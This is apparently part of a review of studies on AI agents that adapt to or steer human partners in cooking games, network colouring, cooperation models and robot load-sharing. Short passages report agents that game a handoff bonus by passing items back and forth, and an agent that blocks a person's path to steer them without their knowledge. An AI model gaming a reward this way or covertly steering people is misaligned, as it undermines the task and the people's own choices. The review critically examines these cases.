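
The agent then learned with CQL as before, but with z as an extra input to the Q-function. Here the strategy can change at any step, whereas in LILI it stays fixed during each interaction.

Hong and colleagues compared this agent with four others:

- an imitation agent
- the plain offline agent from the first experiment, which saw only the current situation
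- a "memory" agent, which also saw the recent situations but had no encoder trained to predict the partner
- an offline version of LILI, which re-estimated the partner's strategy every few steps and could not collect new data

The same ten people tested them, again with 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and agent. The agent with the encoder scored highest and beat offline LILI by a wide margin. Both it and the memory agent did much better than the imitation agent and the plain offline agent. Its lead over the memory agent surprised the researchers, since the two had the same information. They suggest that learning about the partner separately from learning how to act makes training easier.

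In one game in the Open Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the agent blocked its partner's path to the onions and returned to its own work once the partner appeared to be going for the tomatoes. An agent that can't see the recent past can't easily tell which ingredient its partner is going for, because a person standing between the two looks the same whichever way they are walking.

The scores don't show whether the encoder helped the agent change the partner's behavior or only predict it. Better prediction alone can raise scores by preventing collisions and stopping both players from fetching the same ingredient. Offline LILI's lower score is weak evidence about the original method, which depends on collecting new data and on a partner who changes only between interactions.

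Hong and colleagues describe their aim as long-term influence, but the encoder's input covers only four steps. That is enough to show which way someone is walking, but not that they gave up on onions a minute ago. If two people are walking toward the tomatoes and only one has changed their plan for good, the agent can't tell them apart. The eight numbers are therefore closer to a current intention than to a lasting habit. The agent can still stop blocking at the right moment, but it has to infer the person's intention again on every trip.

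The recorded partners also knew they were missing information, so they had a reason to read a block as a hint. Someone without that warning may treat the block as an accident and walk around the agent.

### Did the people change?

Hong and colleagues asked whether scores rose only because the agent played its own part well or also because the human partner's behavior changed. They pointed to the game with the plate, in which the partner put down an onion and plated the soup instead.

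A scripted partner who never changes can help separate the two explanations, because an agent that is simply a faster cook should keep its lead with such a partner. But a partner who always makes the poor choice may hold the whole team back. If the team can't cook until that partner brings ingredients, a better cook has nothing extra to do, and all the agents will score alike. A scripted partner who varied their choices but never responded to the agent would be a better control.

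A score that rises during a game would not show that the partner had changed either. Suppose a pair delivers its first soup at step 60 and another every 30 steps after that. It delivers two soups in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, a 50% rise, although neither player has changed. A fair check would compare how much the score rises with the steering agent and with an imitation agent in the same kitchen, since both games begin with empty pots.

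Players also get better with practice, both within a game and across games. If the researchers divided the games evenly, each tester played at least 48. Someone who learned the layout during the first 100 steps would move faster in the last 100 with any partner.

The repeated games could have provided better evidence. If a tester learned from one agent to prefer tomatoes, they might have kept picking tomatoes in the next game with a different agent. Counting the ingredients they chose in that game would show whether the influence lasted after the steering stopped. It would also reveal a weakness in the comparison, because a habit learned from the steering agent would raise the next agent's score and make the steering agent's lead look smaller.

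Ten testers are also few. Playing thirty games per agent gives a steadier average for each person but doesn't add people, so the researchers were right to calculate the first experiment's standard errors across people instead of games. With ten people who each play with both agents, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the agents only if that difference is about as large as its spread from person to person. Even with a large average gain, one or two people could have ignored the agent or done worse with it.

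Hong and colleagues don't report asking the testers whether they noticed the influence. The two strategies would probably feel different. A plate on the counter looks like help, and the person can leave it there. An agent standing in front of the onions takes away an option, and a player who doesn't know about the bonus can't tell whether the agent is blocking them deliberately or is just badly programmed. Hong and colleagues warn that influence toward the wrong objective could make people perform worse, but the scores can't be used to tell whether the testers would have agreed to the blocking if they had known its purpose.

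## Later cooking-game studies: team scores, real cooperation and what players felt

The steering agents in the previous section outscored the imitation agents, but the scores couldn't show how much the human players had changed. Several later studies look more closely at human-agent teams, some by counting how often one partner uses what the other has done, and others by asking players what they thought of the agent.

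### How a score can rise without teamwork

Suppose a person and an agent cook in a kitchen where either could make soup alone. Each soup needs three onions and earns 20 points. The person puts onions on the counter between them, and the agent cooks the onions and delivers the soup. The designers then replace this agent with a faster one that ignores the onions on the counter, fetches its own and keeps every pot full.

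| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered | 6 | 8 |
| Team score | 120 | 160 |
| Onions the person passed and the agent used | 18 | 0 |

The score rises by a third, but the person now contributes nothing, since the team would still earn 160 without them. Researchers could check for this by having the agent play beside an idle partner and comparing the two scores.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Helping Whom?*, point out that, conversely, a person may do extra work to make up for an idle agent, and the good team score hides how little the agent did. They propose measuring both the score and how often the partners rely on each other.

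### Counting who relies on whom

The method describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it changes. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes a precondition of the second true. For example, when a person puts an onion on the counter, the agent can then pick it up. The person is the giver and the agent is the receiver.

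An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up in the goal, for example as part of a finished soup. It also must not loop, meaning the giver can't get it back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before. Without the second condition, two players could raise the count by passing one onion back and forth.

This measure captures one of the two kinds of influence from the previous section. The count goes up by one when an agent leaves a plate near its partner and the partner uses it to serve soup, but not when an agent blocks the way to the onions, even if the partner changes their plan. Two players who each run their own pot also score zero, although this may be a sensible way to divide the work. Biswas and colleagues chose to focus on cases where one player's action depends on the other's.

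They tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, each trained with a varied population of simulated partners to maximise the team's score. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither player can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either can, but passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it. The main study had 31 participants, and the table shows their teams' averages. An offer here means that the person put down an object the agent could have used.

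| Agent | Score, Counter Circuit | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up | Score, Forced Coordination | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the score was only weakly correlated with constructive interdependence (r = 0.19). Even the COLE teams, which scored highest, had only about one constructive interdependence for every two soups. The best MEP and HSP teams both scored 80, but the MEP team had 1.3 constructive interdependences and the HSP team had 3.5. Biswas and colleagues conclude that agents can earn high scores without getting their partners to cooperate.

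In Forced Coordination, interdependencies and score were strongly correlated (r = 0.81), largely because three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for every soup, which makes four interdependencies. With all four agents, the averages come to between 3.9 and 4.0 interdependencies for every 20 points. The count therefore adds little information beyond the score in that kitchen and is most useful where cooperation is optional.

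The offers are harder to interpret, because someone may put an onion down to free their hands rather than to invite the agent to use it. Agents also left about four offers in ten unused in Forced Coordination, where passing objects is the only way to make soup, so an unused offer doesn't always mean that the agent ignored its partner. Still, the gap between the two kitchens is large. Another test avoided guessing what people meant by using a scripted partner that always put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE left 89% of these offers unused and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP used none, and their teams scored nothing, so in this case the failure did show in the score.

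### Why training produces agents that work alone

Biswas and colleagues attribute the problem to training. An agent can score by working alone whatever its partner does, but may get nothing if it relies on its partner. If working alone earns 3 points, and passing onions earns 4 when the partner responds and 0 otherwise, passing is better on average only if the partner responds more than 75% of the time. Early in training, simulated partners rarely respond that reliably, so the agent learns to work alone and seldom tries passing again.

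One remedy is to reward cooperation during training. Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times the measure of constructive interdependence to the task reward and retrained three of the agents. The agents learned to cooperate steadily more by this measure, but their task reward stayed about the same. They might do better with people who like to pass things, but the researchers did not report testing this.

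Another remedy is to change the task so that nobody can do it alone. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked in which each player can reach only some of the ingredients, so every dish needs both players. This rules out the kind of score gain in the example above. However, the training reward gives 10 points for a finished dish and half a point each time a player interacts with an object. Twenty interactions earn as much as a dish, so the number of dishes measures the team's success better than the total reward does.

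### An agent that works out what kind of partner it has

Benjamin Li's 2026 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *From Following to Leading*, has three parts, on testing teamwork, adapting to a partner and influencing one. The first part introduces ChefBench, an extended version of Overcooked that people and agents can play in a web browser. Li reports that it produces much more varied strategies than earlier versions, which matters for research on steering because a kitchen with only one sensible way to play has no better strategy to steer people towards. He also reports that a large performance gap remains between human and agent teams, and he released recordings of 147 games between human players.

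TALENTS, the agent mentioned in the first section, sorts its partners into types. Its designers recorded games between simulated players and trained a neural network to predict each player's next actions. They then grouped similar ways of playing into types and trained the agent with simulated partners of every type.

During a game, TALENTS gives each partner type a weight, and all the weights start out equal. Each type predicts the partner's next action, and the agent raises the weights of the types that predicted well. It then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all the types, so that none falls close to zero and the agent can notice when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, and each action is four times as probable under the partner's real type as under the other. After 50 actions of one type, an agent that never shared weight would need 51 actions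 of the other type to change its estimate. An agent that shared 5% of the weight at each step would need three. In simulations where the partner changed halfway through, a version without sharing did worse in the second half.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports the human study, in which 119 people recruited online each played a four-minute round with each of three agents. One was TALENTS. Another, GAMMA, trained with computer-generated partners but did not sort them into types. The third learned a single best response to a whole population of partners. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents.

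After each round, participants answered seven-point questionnaires on workload, trust, satisfaction, coordination and how smoothly the team had worked. The researchers report that people trusted TALENTS more than the best-response agent and found working with it smoother, but report no such advantage over GAMMA. They excluded inactive players' games and the ratings of people who failed attention checks. Judging by the test results, the score analysis included about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64, so nearly half of the participants are missing from the ratings.

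The researchers also slowed the agents to human speed. The game allows ten actions a second, but people usually take three or four. Without this limit, the agents could have raised the score just by working faster than their partners.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* reports that, with simulated partners, TALENTS had the highest score in three of the four kitchens but averaged only 28 points in Forced Coordination, compared with 70 for the best-response agent. The researchers think that many of its training partners were unskilled or uncooperative, so it earned too little reward to learn the task well. Its overall lead is therefore not clear evidence of better cooperation. Counting constructive interdependencies in the games with people would help to show whether it cooperates better.

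### Shaping how a partner learns

TALENTS adapts to its partner but does not try to change them. The third part of Li's thesis describes an agent that models how its partner learns and uses that model to steer them towards better conventions.

The two-strategy task shows why a model of learning is useful. Suppose the person keeps an estimate of how likely the robot is to do B, starting at zero, and switches to B once the estimate passes 3/7. If they move the estimate 20% of the way towards what they see each round, the robot has to do B for three rounds before they switch. If they move it only 5% of the way, the robot has to do B for eleven rounds. By the rule from the first section, leading is worthwhile in tasks of more than 12 rounds with the faster learner and more than 44 with the slower one. An agent that only classified the person as someone who does A would treat both people the same.

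Li's abstract reports human studies for ChefBench and TALENTS but none for shaping how a partner learns. The evidence from people therefore supports only adapting to a partner's type. The next section covers a three-player cooking study in which people played with an agent designed to influence its teammates.

### What people preferred, and what it cost

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a simpler game to study what people want from an AI teammate. A person and an agent moved around a circular arena, catching moving targets worth different numbers of points for a shared team score. Each target could be caught only once, and a marker showed which one each player was pursuing.

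The researchers built five agents from the same planning algorithm. Each of the 287 participants played with two of them, once with up to five targets on screen and once with up to 15. Participants then rated both agents on eight statements, chose the one they preferred and explained why in their own words. Each percentage is how often people chose that agent over the other one they had played with, so 50% means no overall preference.

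| Agent | What it did | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Went for the best targets, whatever the person was doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left the targets the person was heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stayed in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
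| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but took the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

People clearly disliked the Ignorant agent, even though its teams did well. With few targets, Ignorant teams had the highest average score, closely followed by Omit teams. With many targets, Omit teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. People who preferred Omit to Ignorant therefore gave up few or no points. Mayer and colleagues recommend only Ignorant and Omit when the team's score matters most, so people who preferred Divide or Bottom-Feeder probably gave up more.

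The Ignorant agent earned the most points itself, while its human partners earned the fewest. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a notable effect on which agent people chose, but they preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they were also less likely to choose an agent that had taken targets they were already pursuing.

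Participants gave similar reasons in their written comments. One said that an agent "felt like it was competing against me". Another liked that an agent spent most of its time away from where they were playing, because they felt less crowded. Ratings of "I understood the bot's intentions" did not differ between agents, so people did not find the Ignorant agent harder to understand. This may be because the markers showed everyone where the agent was going. Showing people what an agent is doing may therefore not be enough to make them accept it.

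The ratings predicted people's choices in more than 80% of cases, compared with 62% for scores and other recorded behaviour. Mayer and colleagues take this to mean that ratings capture something the recorded measures miss. But one of the statements people rated was "The bot was fun to play with", which is close to asking them which agent they would choose.

Participants also had little reason to care about the score, because everyone received the same $5. Someone whose pay depended on the team's points might accept a less considerate partner. Participants in the TALENTS study could earn a bonus of up to $3 for performance, but they did not choose between a better-scoring agent and a more considerate one.

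None of the five agents tried to change the person's strategy, so the study doesn't measure how people react to steering. Its results do suggest that people would resent an agent that blocks their way to the onions more than one that leaves a plate nearby, because blocking interferes with what they have already chosen to do, much as the Ignorant agent did when it took the person's target. Similarly, in lane merging, people trusted the most influential car least.

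### Asking about influence directly

Neither the TALENTS questionnaires nor the eight statements in the target game covered whether people thought the agent had changed what they did. *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, a Science News Explores report on the 2023 offline learning study, notes that people will want to be able to tell when an AI is affecting their choices in ways they don't like.

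Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) directly varied an AI teammate's influence, meaning how much it affected the resources the team shared, in *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*. In a kitchen, for example, an agent would gain influence by using more of the pots. The researchers measured performance and perception and also collected participants' own accounts.

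They found that people's performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, and that people could be encouraged to improve when its influence shrank. People who worked with a highly influential AI also felt a greater mental workload.

This suggests that a steering agent should do less as its partner improves. However, people may also perform better because the AI leaves them more to work with. In the target game, people scored higher with agents that left them more targets, but that doesn't mean the agents taught them anything. Only a later test without the AI, with the same resources for everyone, would show whether people had become more skilled.

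People can follow an agent's lead and still dislike it, so whether they accept its influence is a separate question. Flathmann's three-study dissertation, *How to Make Agents and Influence Teammates*, examines AI teammates' social influence and people's willingness to accept it.

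## Steering a group instead of one person

Like the pair in the two-strategy task, groups can get stuck in a poor arrangement, and often no member can see what a better one would look like. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tried to free such groups by replacing three of the 20 members in each with simple bots that sometimes acted at random.

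### Why a group gets stuck

Each player controls one point in a network and gives it one of three colours. The group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. Players see only their own colour and those of the players linked to them, and they can change colour at any time. Everyone received $2 plus a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and disappeared if the group had not finished within five minutes. Every network had a solution, but some had only six and others had 13,824.

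A sensible player picks the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours. If everyone does this, the group can get stuck with a clash remaining, because no single player can reduce the number of clashes by changing colour. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, describe the smallest network where this happens with two colours. Two central players, X and Y, are linked to each other. X is also linked to two outer players, a and b, and Y to two others, c and d.

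| | X | Y | a | b | c | d | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | green | green | purple | purple | purple | purple | 1 |
| a picks green at random | green | green | green | purple | purple | purple | 2 |
| X switches to purple | purple | green | green | purple | purple | purple | 1 |
| b switches to green | purple | green | green | green | purple | purple | 0 |

In the first row, X clashes only with Y. Switching to purple would make X clash with both a and b, so X stays green, and Y stays green for the same reason. The outer players have no clashes, so they have no reason to switch. Once a makes a mistake, purple becomes the better colour for X, and the other players' ordinary choices resolve the remaining clashes.

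The mistake fails if a moves again before X does, because a goes back to purple and the group is stuck again. When players move in random order, a mistake by a frees the group half the time. A mistake by X frees it two-thirds of the time, because either a or b can respond before X changes back. In this network, a random move therefore helps more often when the central player makes it.

Jones and colleagues calculated that six players who start with random colours and always make the locally best choice get stuck about 24% of the time (29 cases out of 120). By their approximate formula, this falls to 9% if each player has a 15% chance of being one who sometimes acts at random, but only to 17% if such players do so only when they have a clash. The outer players in a stuck network have no clash, so they would never act at random. Deadlocks with three colours are larger and more complicated,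 so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how often Shirado and Christakis's groups got stuck.

### Which bots helped

The bots made a decision every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as people do. A bot normally switched to the least common colour among its neighbours, or kept its colour if that was already the least common. Depending on the condition, it instead picked one of the three colours at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the three bots at the points with the most links, at those with the fewest, or at random. They ran 20 groups for each of the nine combinations of randomness and placement and 30 groups without bots, with 4,000 participants in all, and didn't tell the players that there were bots.

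The table shows how many groups solved the problem and the median time in seconds, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds. Among groups with only people, 20 of 30 succeeded, and the median time was 232 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 12 of 20 (171 s) | 17 of 20 (103 s) | 10 of 20 (298 s) |
| Fewest links | 10 of 20 (267 s) | 13 of 20 (159 s) | 14 of 20 (71 s) |
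| Random | 9 of 20 (300 s) | 11 of 20 (269 s) | 10 of 20 (297 s) |

Only groups with central bots that made 10% random choices did significantly better than groups of people alone, with a 56% shorter median time (p = 0.015). This was one of nine comparisons, which weakens the evidence. But a test in the paper's supplement that adjusts for each network's difficulty gives p = 0.005, which stays just below 0.05 when multiplied by nine to correct for the number of comparisons. The median time alone would be misleading, because groups with bots at the edge that made 30% random choices had the fastest median, but six of those 20 groups never finished.

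Bots that never acted at random were no better than the people they replaced. In central positions, they reduced the number of clashes but made deadlocks last longer. Central bots that chose at random 30% of the time shortened the deadlocks but caused more clashes. Between them, three such bots make an arbitrary colour change about every 2.5 seconds, compared with every 7.5 seconds when 10% of their choices are random, so their neighbours have little time to settle.

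The researchers also tried fixing three central players in colours taken from a known solution. Eighteen of these 20 groups succeeded, with a median time of 133 seconds, which was not significantly different from the best bots. With 20 groups on each side, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the bots achieved a similar result without anyone knowing a solution in advance. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

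### How the players changed

Shirado and Christakis also measured what the people did, which the cooking-game scores could not show. In groups of people only, participants made a choice that increased the number of clashes in about 4% of the opportunities to do so. By the supplement's estimates, each additional neighbour that was a bot making 10% of its choices at random raised a person's odds of making such a choice by about 20%. Bots that made no random choices had almost no effect on these odds. When the 10% bots were in central positions, deadlocks were also shorter between pairs of people who were not linked to a bot.

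The bots therefore changed how people played, but no bot chose its moves to influence anyone. The designers steered the group by setting the bots' positions and the amount of randomness in their choices.

In another experiment with 340 people, the researchers labelled the bots on players' screens. These groups took 153 seconds, compared with 103 for groups on the same networks with unlabelled bots. The researchers call both figures means in their supplement, but 103 is the median. The difference was not significant (p = 0.435), and they conclude that the bots work even if people know about them. But the test would probably not have detected a partial loss of the benefit, and they don't directly compare solution times between groups with labelled bots and groups without bots. One player concentrated on the human neighbours because the bots seemed to know what they were doing. Another began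 changing colour repeatedly to help the bots resolve their other clashes. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise found that the group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation in a game where people contribute to a shared fund, while labelling one member as human or AI did not.

The more randomly the bots acted, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, and people preferred the bots that never acted at random. Someone next to a useful bot sees a neighbour who keeps making mistakes but can't see the distant clash that those mistakes resolve.

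Players were also paid only when the whole network was solved, so they had no reason to stick to their own colours. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017) suggests adding rewards for local success, as in a supply chain where each firm has its own targets. People might then be less willing to give up a choice that suits them.

### Rewarding a machine for getting teammates to act

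Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS) learns how teammates respond, whereas the colouring bots needed no knowledge of their neighbours' habits. Sheng and Paleja (2026) developed it in *Beyond Partner Diversity* for the cooking game, which they extended to three players.

In the first stage, five simulated teams learn to play. Each agent receives the task reward, a small bonus for behaving differently from the other teams, and a reward for influence. To calculate the influence reward, the method picks the action expected to change the kitchen most, judged by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. One neural network predicts the chance that a teammate will take that action within four steps, using only the current situation. Another makes the same prediction but also knows what the agent has just done. The reward is

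influence reward = average over teammates of max(chance given the agent's action − chance without it, 0)

Suppose an agent puts an onion on a counter, which raises one teammate's chance of the key action from 20% to 50% and lowers the other's from 30% to 25%. The decrease counts as 0, so the reward is (0.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.15. In practice the average reward is closer to 0.001 a step. Sheng and Paleja multiply it by 5, but it is still tiny compared with the 20 points for a soup. It matters most early in training, when the agents rarely finish a soup.

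Rewarding a specific event worked much worse than rewarding influence. In Pipeline, a kitchen where onions pass along a chain of players before reaching a pot, three simulated agents scored 105 with ordinary training and 156 with the influence reward. With a bonus for every handoff they scored 48, partly because some teams passed items back and forth to collect the bonus. Extending the influence reward's time window from four steps to seven reduced the Pipeline score by about a third, probably because a teammate is quite likely to take the key action within seven steps anyway.

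### Steering play towards the stronger teams

In the second stage, a network learns to recognise which of the five teams a stretch of 20 steps most resembles. It outputs a probability for each team. Each team also has a quality score between 0 and 1, based on how well it plays. The quality of the current play is

Q = sum over teams of (probability of resembling the team × the team's quality)

In the third stage, a new agent trains with partners from the five teams, whose policies are now fixed. It earns the task reward plus half of any rise in Q over the next ten steps. For example, if there were only two teams, of quality 0.2 and 1, play that looks 70% like the weaker team would have a Q of 0.44. If it looked only 40% like the weaker team ten steps later, Q would be 0.68 and the agent would earn a bonus of 0.12.

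The agent earns a bonus when Q rises but loses nothing when Q falls, so it could let play get worse and then earn the bonus again by improving it, much as the other agents exchanged items for the handoff bonus. Sheng and Paleja left out a penalty to keep training stable, but kept the bonus small relative to the task reward, which limits the problem. A penalty for falls equal to the bonus for rises would remove the incentive.

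The method also assumes that at least one of the five teams plays in a way that people can and want to join. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the agent can't steer towards a form of cooperation that none of the teams discovered. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, the trained agents still did worse than a simple hand-written rule for passing items along.

### The study with two people and one machine

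Thirty people took part, but only 20 played in teams of two people and one machine, for a total of ten teams. The other ten each played alone with the machine. Everyone played in three kitchens with each of three machines, IBTS, MEP and GAMMA. MEP and GAMMA rely on varied simulated partners. The game moved on only when every player had chosen an action, so speed gave the machines no advantage. Players were not allowed to talk.

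The largest gains came in one kitchen for each team size. These are average team scores.

| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

In Forced Coordination, IBTS scored 10% more than MEP and 13% more than GAMMA when playing with two real people (p = 0.035 for both). With one person, it scored 16% more than MEP (p = 0.039) and 45% more than GAMMA (p = 0.0039). The last p-value is the smallest this two-sided test can give with ten people after correction, so all ten must have scored higher with IBTS than with GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja report no significant gains in the other two kitchens for either team size. In simulation, however, the clearest gains for both team sizes came in Pipeline.

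The study doesn't show whether steering caused these gains. IBTS differed from the other machines both in the teams it trained with and in the steering bonus, and no version without the bonus played with people. Sheng and Paleja also left out TALENTS, the agent that sorts partners into types, because its hand-designed high-level actions would have given it extra knowledge of the task.

Participants generally rated IBTS well compared with the other two machines on fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work, but they trusted their human teammates more than any machine. The questionnaires had no question about whether people felt led. The scores alone are also not enough to tell whether the machine improved or disrupted cooperation between the two people, and Sheng and Paleja raise the risk of disruption. They released recordings of all 90 games, so others could count how often the two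 people helped each other when playing with each machine.

### What each method has to know

Adding noise takes much less work than influence training. The colouring bots followed a rule of a few lines, while IBTS took about 16 hours to train the five teams and three days to train an agent that plays with them. But the bots' designers needed to know the network, because the bots helped only in the positions with the most links. Finding those positions may be hard in an office or on a road.

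Noise also works only if other people's ordinary choices then lead to a solution, so it would fail in the two-strategy task. Suppose the robot does A but occasionally tries B for one round, and the person always gives the best reply to its last move. The team earns nothing in that round or in the next, when the person does B and the robot is back on A. The team loses 6 points, and both go back to doing A. To move the person to B for good, the robot has to keep doing B, which requires a plan and some idea of how quickly the person will follow.

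An agent like IBTS can take a longer series of steps, such as handing items to the right teammate in the right order. This approach depends on people responding somewhat like the agent's simulated partners. If they don't, the agent may wrongly judge that their play resembles a strong team's and encourage the wrong behavior.

### How many agents a group should have

The colouring experiment always used three bots in a group of 20, and Shirado and Christakis left the question of what share of bots works best to later work. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) study that question in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, using a mathematical model and computer simulations rather than an experiment with people. They look at cooperation in which people give something up to help others, whereas everyone in the colouring game wanted the same result.

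In their main example, each player has four neighbours. A cooperator gives up 0.4 to give a neighbour 1.4, and a defector gives nothing. Players occasionally copy a neighbour's strategy, more often that of a neighbour with a higher payoff. The researchers place agents with fixed strategies at random in the network. Neutral agents neither give nor take. Tit-for-tat agents cooperate with cooperators and refuse to help defectors.

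A few agents can't protect cooperators from defectors, while too many keep cooperators apart, so cooperation can't spread. In both the formula and the simulations, cooperation therefore peaks at an intermediate share of agents, between 40% and 50% in this example. Putting the example's numbers into the formula gives the following.

| | No agents | Neutral agents, best share (about 48%) | Tit-for-tat agents, best share (about 42%) |
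|---|---|---|---|
| People who cooperate | 42% | 56% | 78% |
| Average earnings per person | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The second row, which follows from the payoffs, shows a problem with using cooperation as the goal. Neutral agents increase the share of people who cooperate, but they replace nearly half of each person's neighbours and give nothing, so people earn less and the group performs worse than it would without them. Tit-for-tat agents raise both cooperation and earnings, partly because they also give to cooperators.

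The best share of agents depends on what the agents do and on how people decide, and Fu and colleagues note that real people may not change their behaviour by copying successful neighbours. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had bots intervene in whom people were linked to during a similar game, with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Cooperation rose from 60% to 79%, although it usually declines over time in such games. They report that even a single bot could help, and that the bots still worked when people knew they were bots. A group may therefore need far fewer agents if the agents can change who is linked to whom.

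Testing the model's prediction would require varying the share of agents in groups that include real people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied it from 0% to 75% in a task where partners gradually settle on a shared description. That task requires coordination but no personal sacrifice, and only six people were in the condition with 75% agents, so the study can't show how many agents best support cooperation that requires sacrifice.

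## Moving a load together: whether the human or the robot leads

Two partners who hold the same object can't ignore each other, as players acting separately could in the colouring and cooking games, because each immediately feels the other's force. When HERB and a person moved a table, they had to settle which way to turn it. Partners who already agree on the route still have to settle who pushes and how hard. Researchers often describe leading and following as a division of this effort, although a leader may also set the pace or choose the direction.

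### Forces that move the load and forces that cancel

Suppose a person and a robot hold opposite ends of a table on wheels and want to move it along the line between them. Either could do this alone, the person by pushing or the robot by pulling. If the person pushes forwards with 30 N and the robot pushes back with 10 N, the table moves as if only 20 N acted on it. The other 10 N from the person and the robot's 10 N cancel and squeeze the table. To turn the table or move it sideways, each partner has to supply a particular sideways force at their own end, so only the force along the line between them can be divided freely.

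Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012), in *The role of roles*, divide it with a sharing parameter, s, which normally runs from −1 to 1. If the table needs a force F along that line, then

robot's force = F × (1 + s)/2

person's force = F × (1 − s)/2

The table in their experiment weighed 44 kg, and its wheels had about 14 N of friction. Accelerating it at 0.5 m/s² takes 44 × 0.5 = 22 N, plus 14 N to overcome friction, or about 36 N in all.

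| Sharing parameter, s | Robot's force | Person's force | Force wasted on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 N | 36 N | 0 N |
| 0 | 18 N | 18 N | 0 N |
| 0.5 | 27 N | 9 N | 0 N |
| 1 | 36 N | 0 N | 0 N |
| 1.5 | 45 N | −9 N | 9 N |

The table moves the same way in every row, so s determines only who does the work. In the last row, the person holds the table back while the robot pulls too hard. Mörtl and colleagues kept s between −1 and 1 to avoid planning for this kind of wasted effort.

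The robot can estimate the person's force without a sensor on their side by working out the total force from the table's motion and subtracting its own. The estimate is correct only if the robot's model of the table is right. If a rough patch of floor adds 4 N of friction that the model leaves out, a person who isn't pushing at all will seem to be pushing back with 4 N.

### One fixed scheme and two that change

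Mörtl and colleagues compared three ways of setting s. In the fixed scheme, s stayed at 0, so the robot always planned to supply half of the force.

In the continuous scheme, s started at −1, with the person doing all of the work that could be shared. Pushing in the expected direction counted as agreement and raised s by 0.02 per second for each newton. A push of less than 10 N, or none, counted as "silent agreement" and had the same effect as 10 N. Pushing the opposite way lowered s by 0.04 per second for each newton. A steady 25 N push in the expected direction would hand all of the shared work to the robot in four seconds, and not pushing would do so in ten. Resisting with 25 N would then return all of it to the person in two seconds.

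The stepped scheme used three levels, −1, 0 and 1, and responded to the direction of the person's force but not its size. Going from the lowest level to the highest took ten seconds of agreement, and coming back down took about one second of resistance. The researchers thought people might find a few distinct roles easier to understand than a gradual change.

### What 18 people did and how they felt

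Each of the 18 participants used one hand to move the table with a human-sized mobile robot through a cluttered lab. They took the table to four marked parking positions and back, three times with each scheme, and the order of the schemes varied between people. They could not talk or lift the table. The obstacles left only one sensible path, so the partners could disagree about pace and effort but not the route.

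People finished significantly faster with the continuous scheme than with the stepped or fixed one, and they also pushed least. The stepped scheme was no faster than the fixed one, and people pushed hardest with it, even though the robot supplied about as much force as in the continuous scheme. Mörtl and colleagues saw people speeding up and slowing down as they adjusted to the changes in level. Yet the partners wasted the least force working against each other in the stepped scheme, so the amount of force wasted this way is a poor guide to how well a pair is doing.

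The schemes ranked differently in people's ratings. People felt less comfortable with the stepped scheme than with the other two, and found the robot less predictable than in the fixed scheme. But they felt more in control of the table with the stepped scheme than with the continuous one. The researchers suggest that people pushed and pulled more forcefully because they couldn't predict the robot's next move, and that this made them feel in control. If so, people can report more control because they are working harder to cope with their partner.

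Mörtl and colleagues conclude that the continuous scheme was objectively better but that people preferred the fixed one because its behaviour was more obvious. The preference is less certain, because every significant difference in ratings that they list involves the stepped scheme, and none is between the fixed and continuous schemes. There is good evidence that people disliked abrupt changes in the robot's share, but only weak evidence that they gave up comfort or trust for the continuous scheme's faster times.

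The study also can't show that adapting to the person caused the gain. The continuous robot spent most of its time near its maximum share, while the fixed robot never went above half. A fixed robot that always did all of the shared work might have been just as fast. Comparing the continuous robot with that one would show how much responding to the person's force helped.

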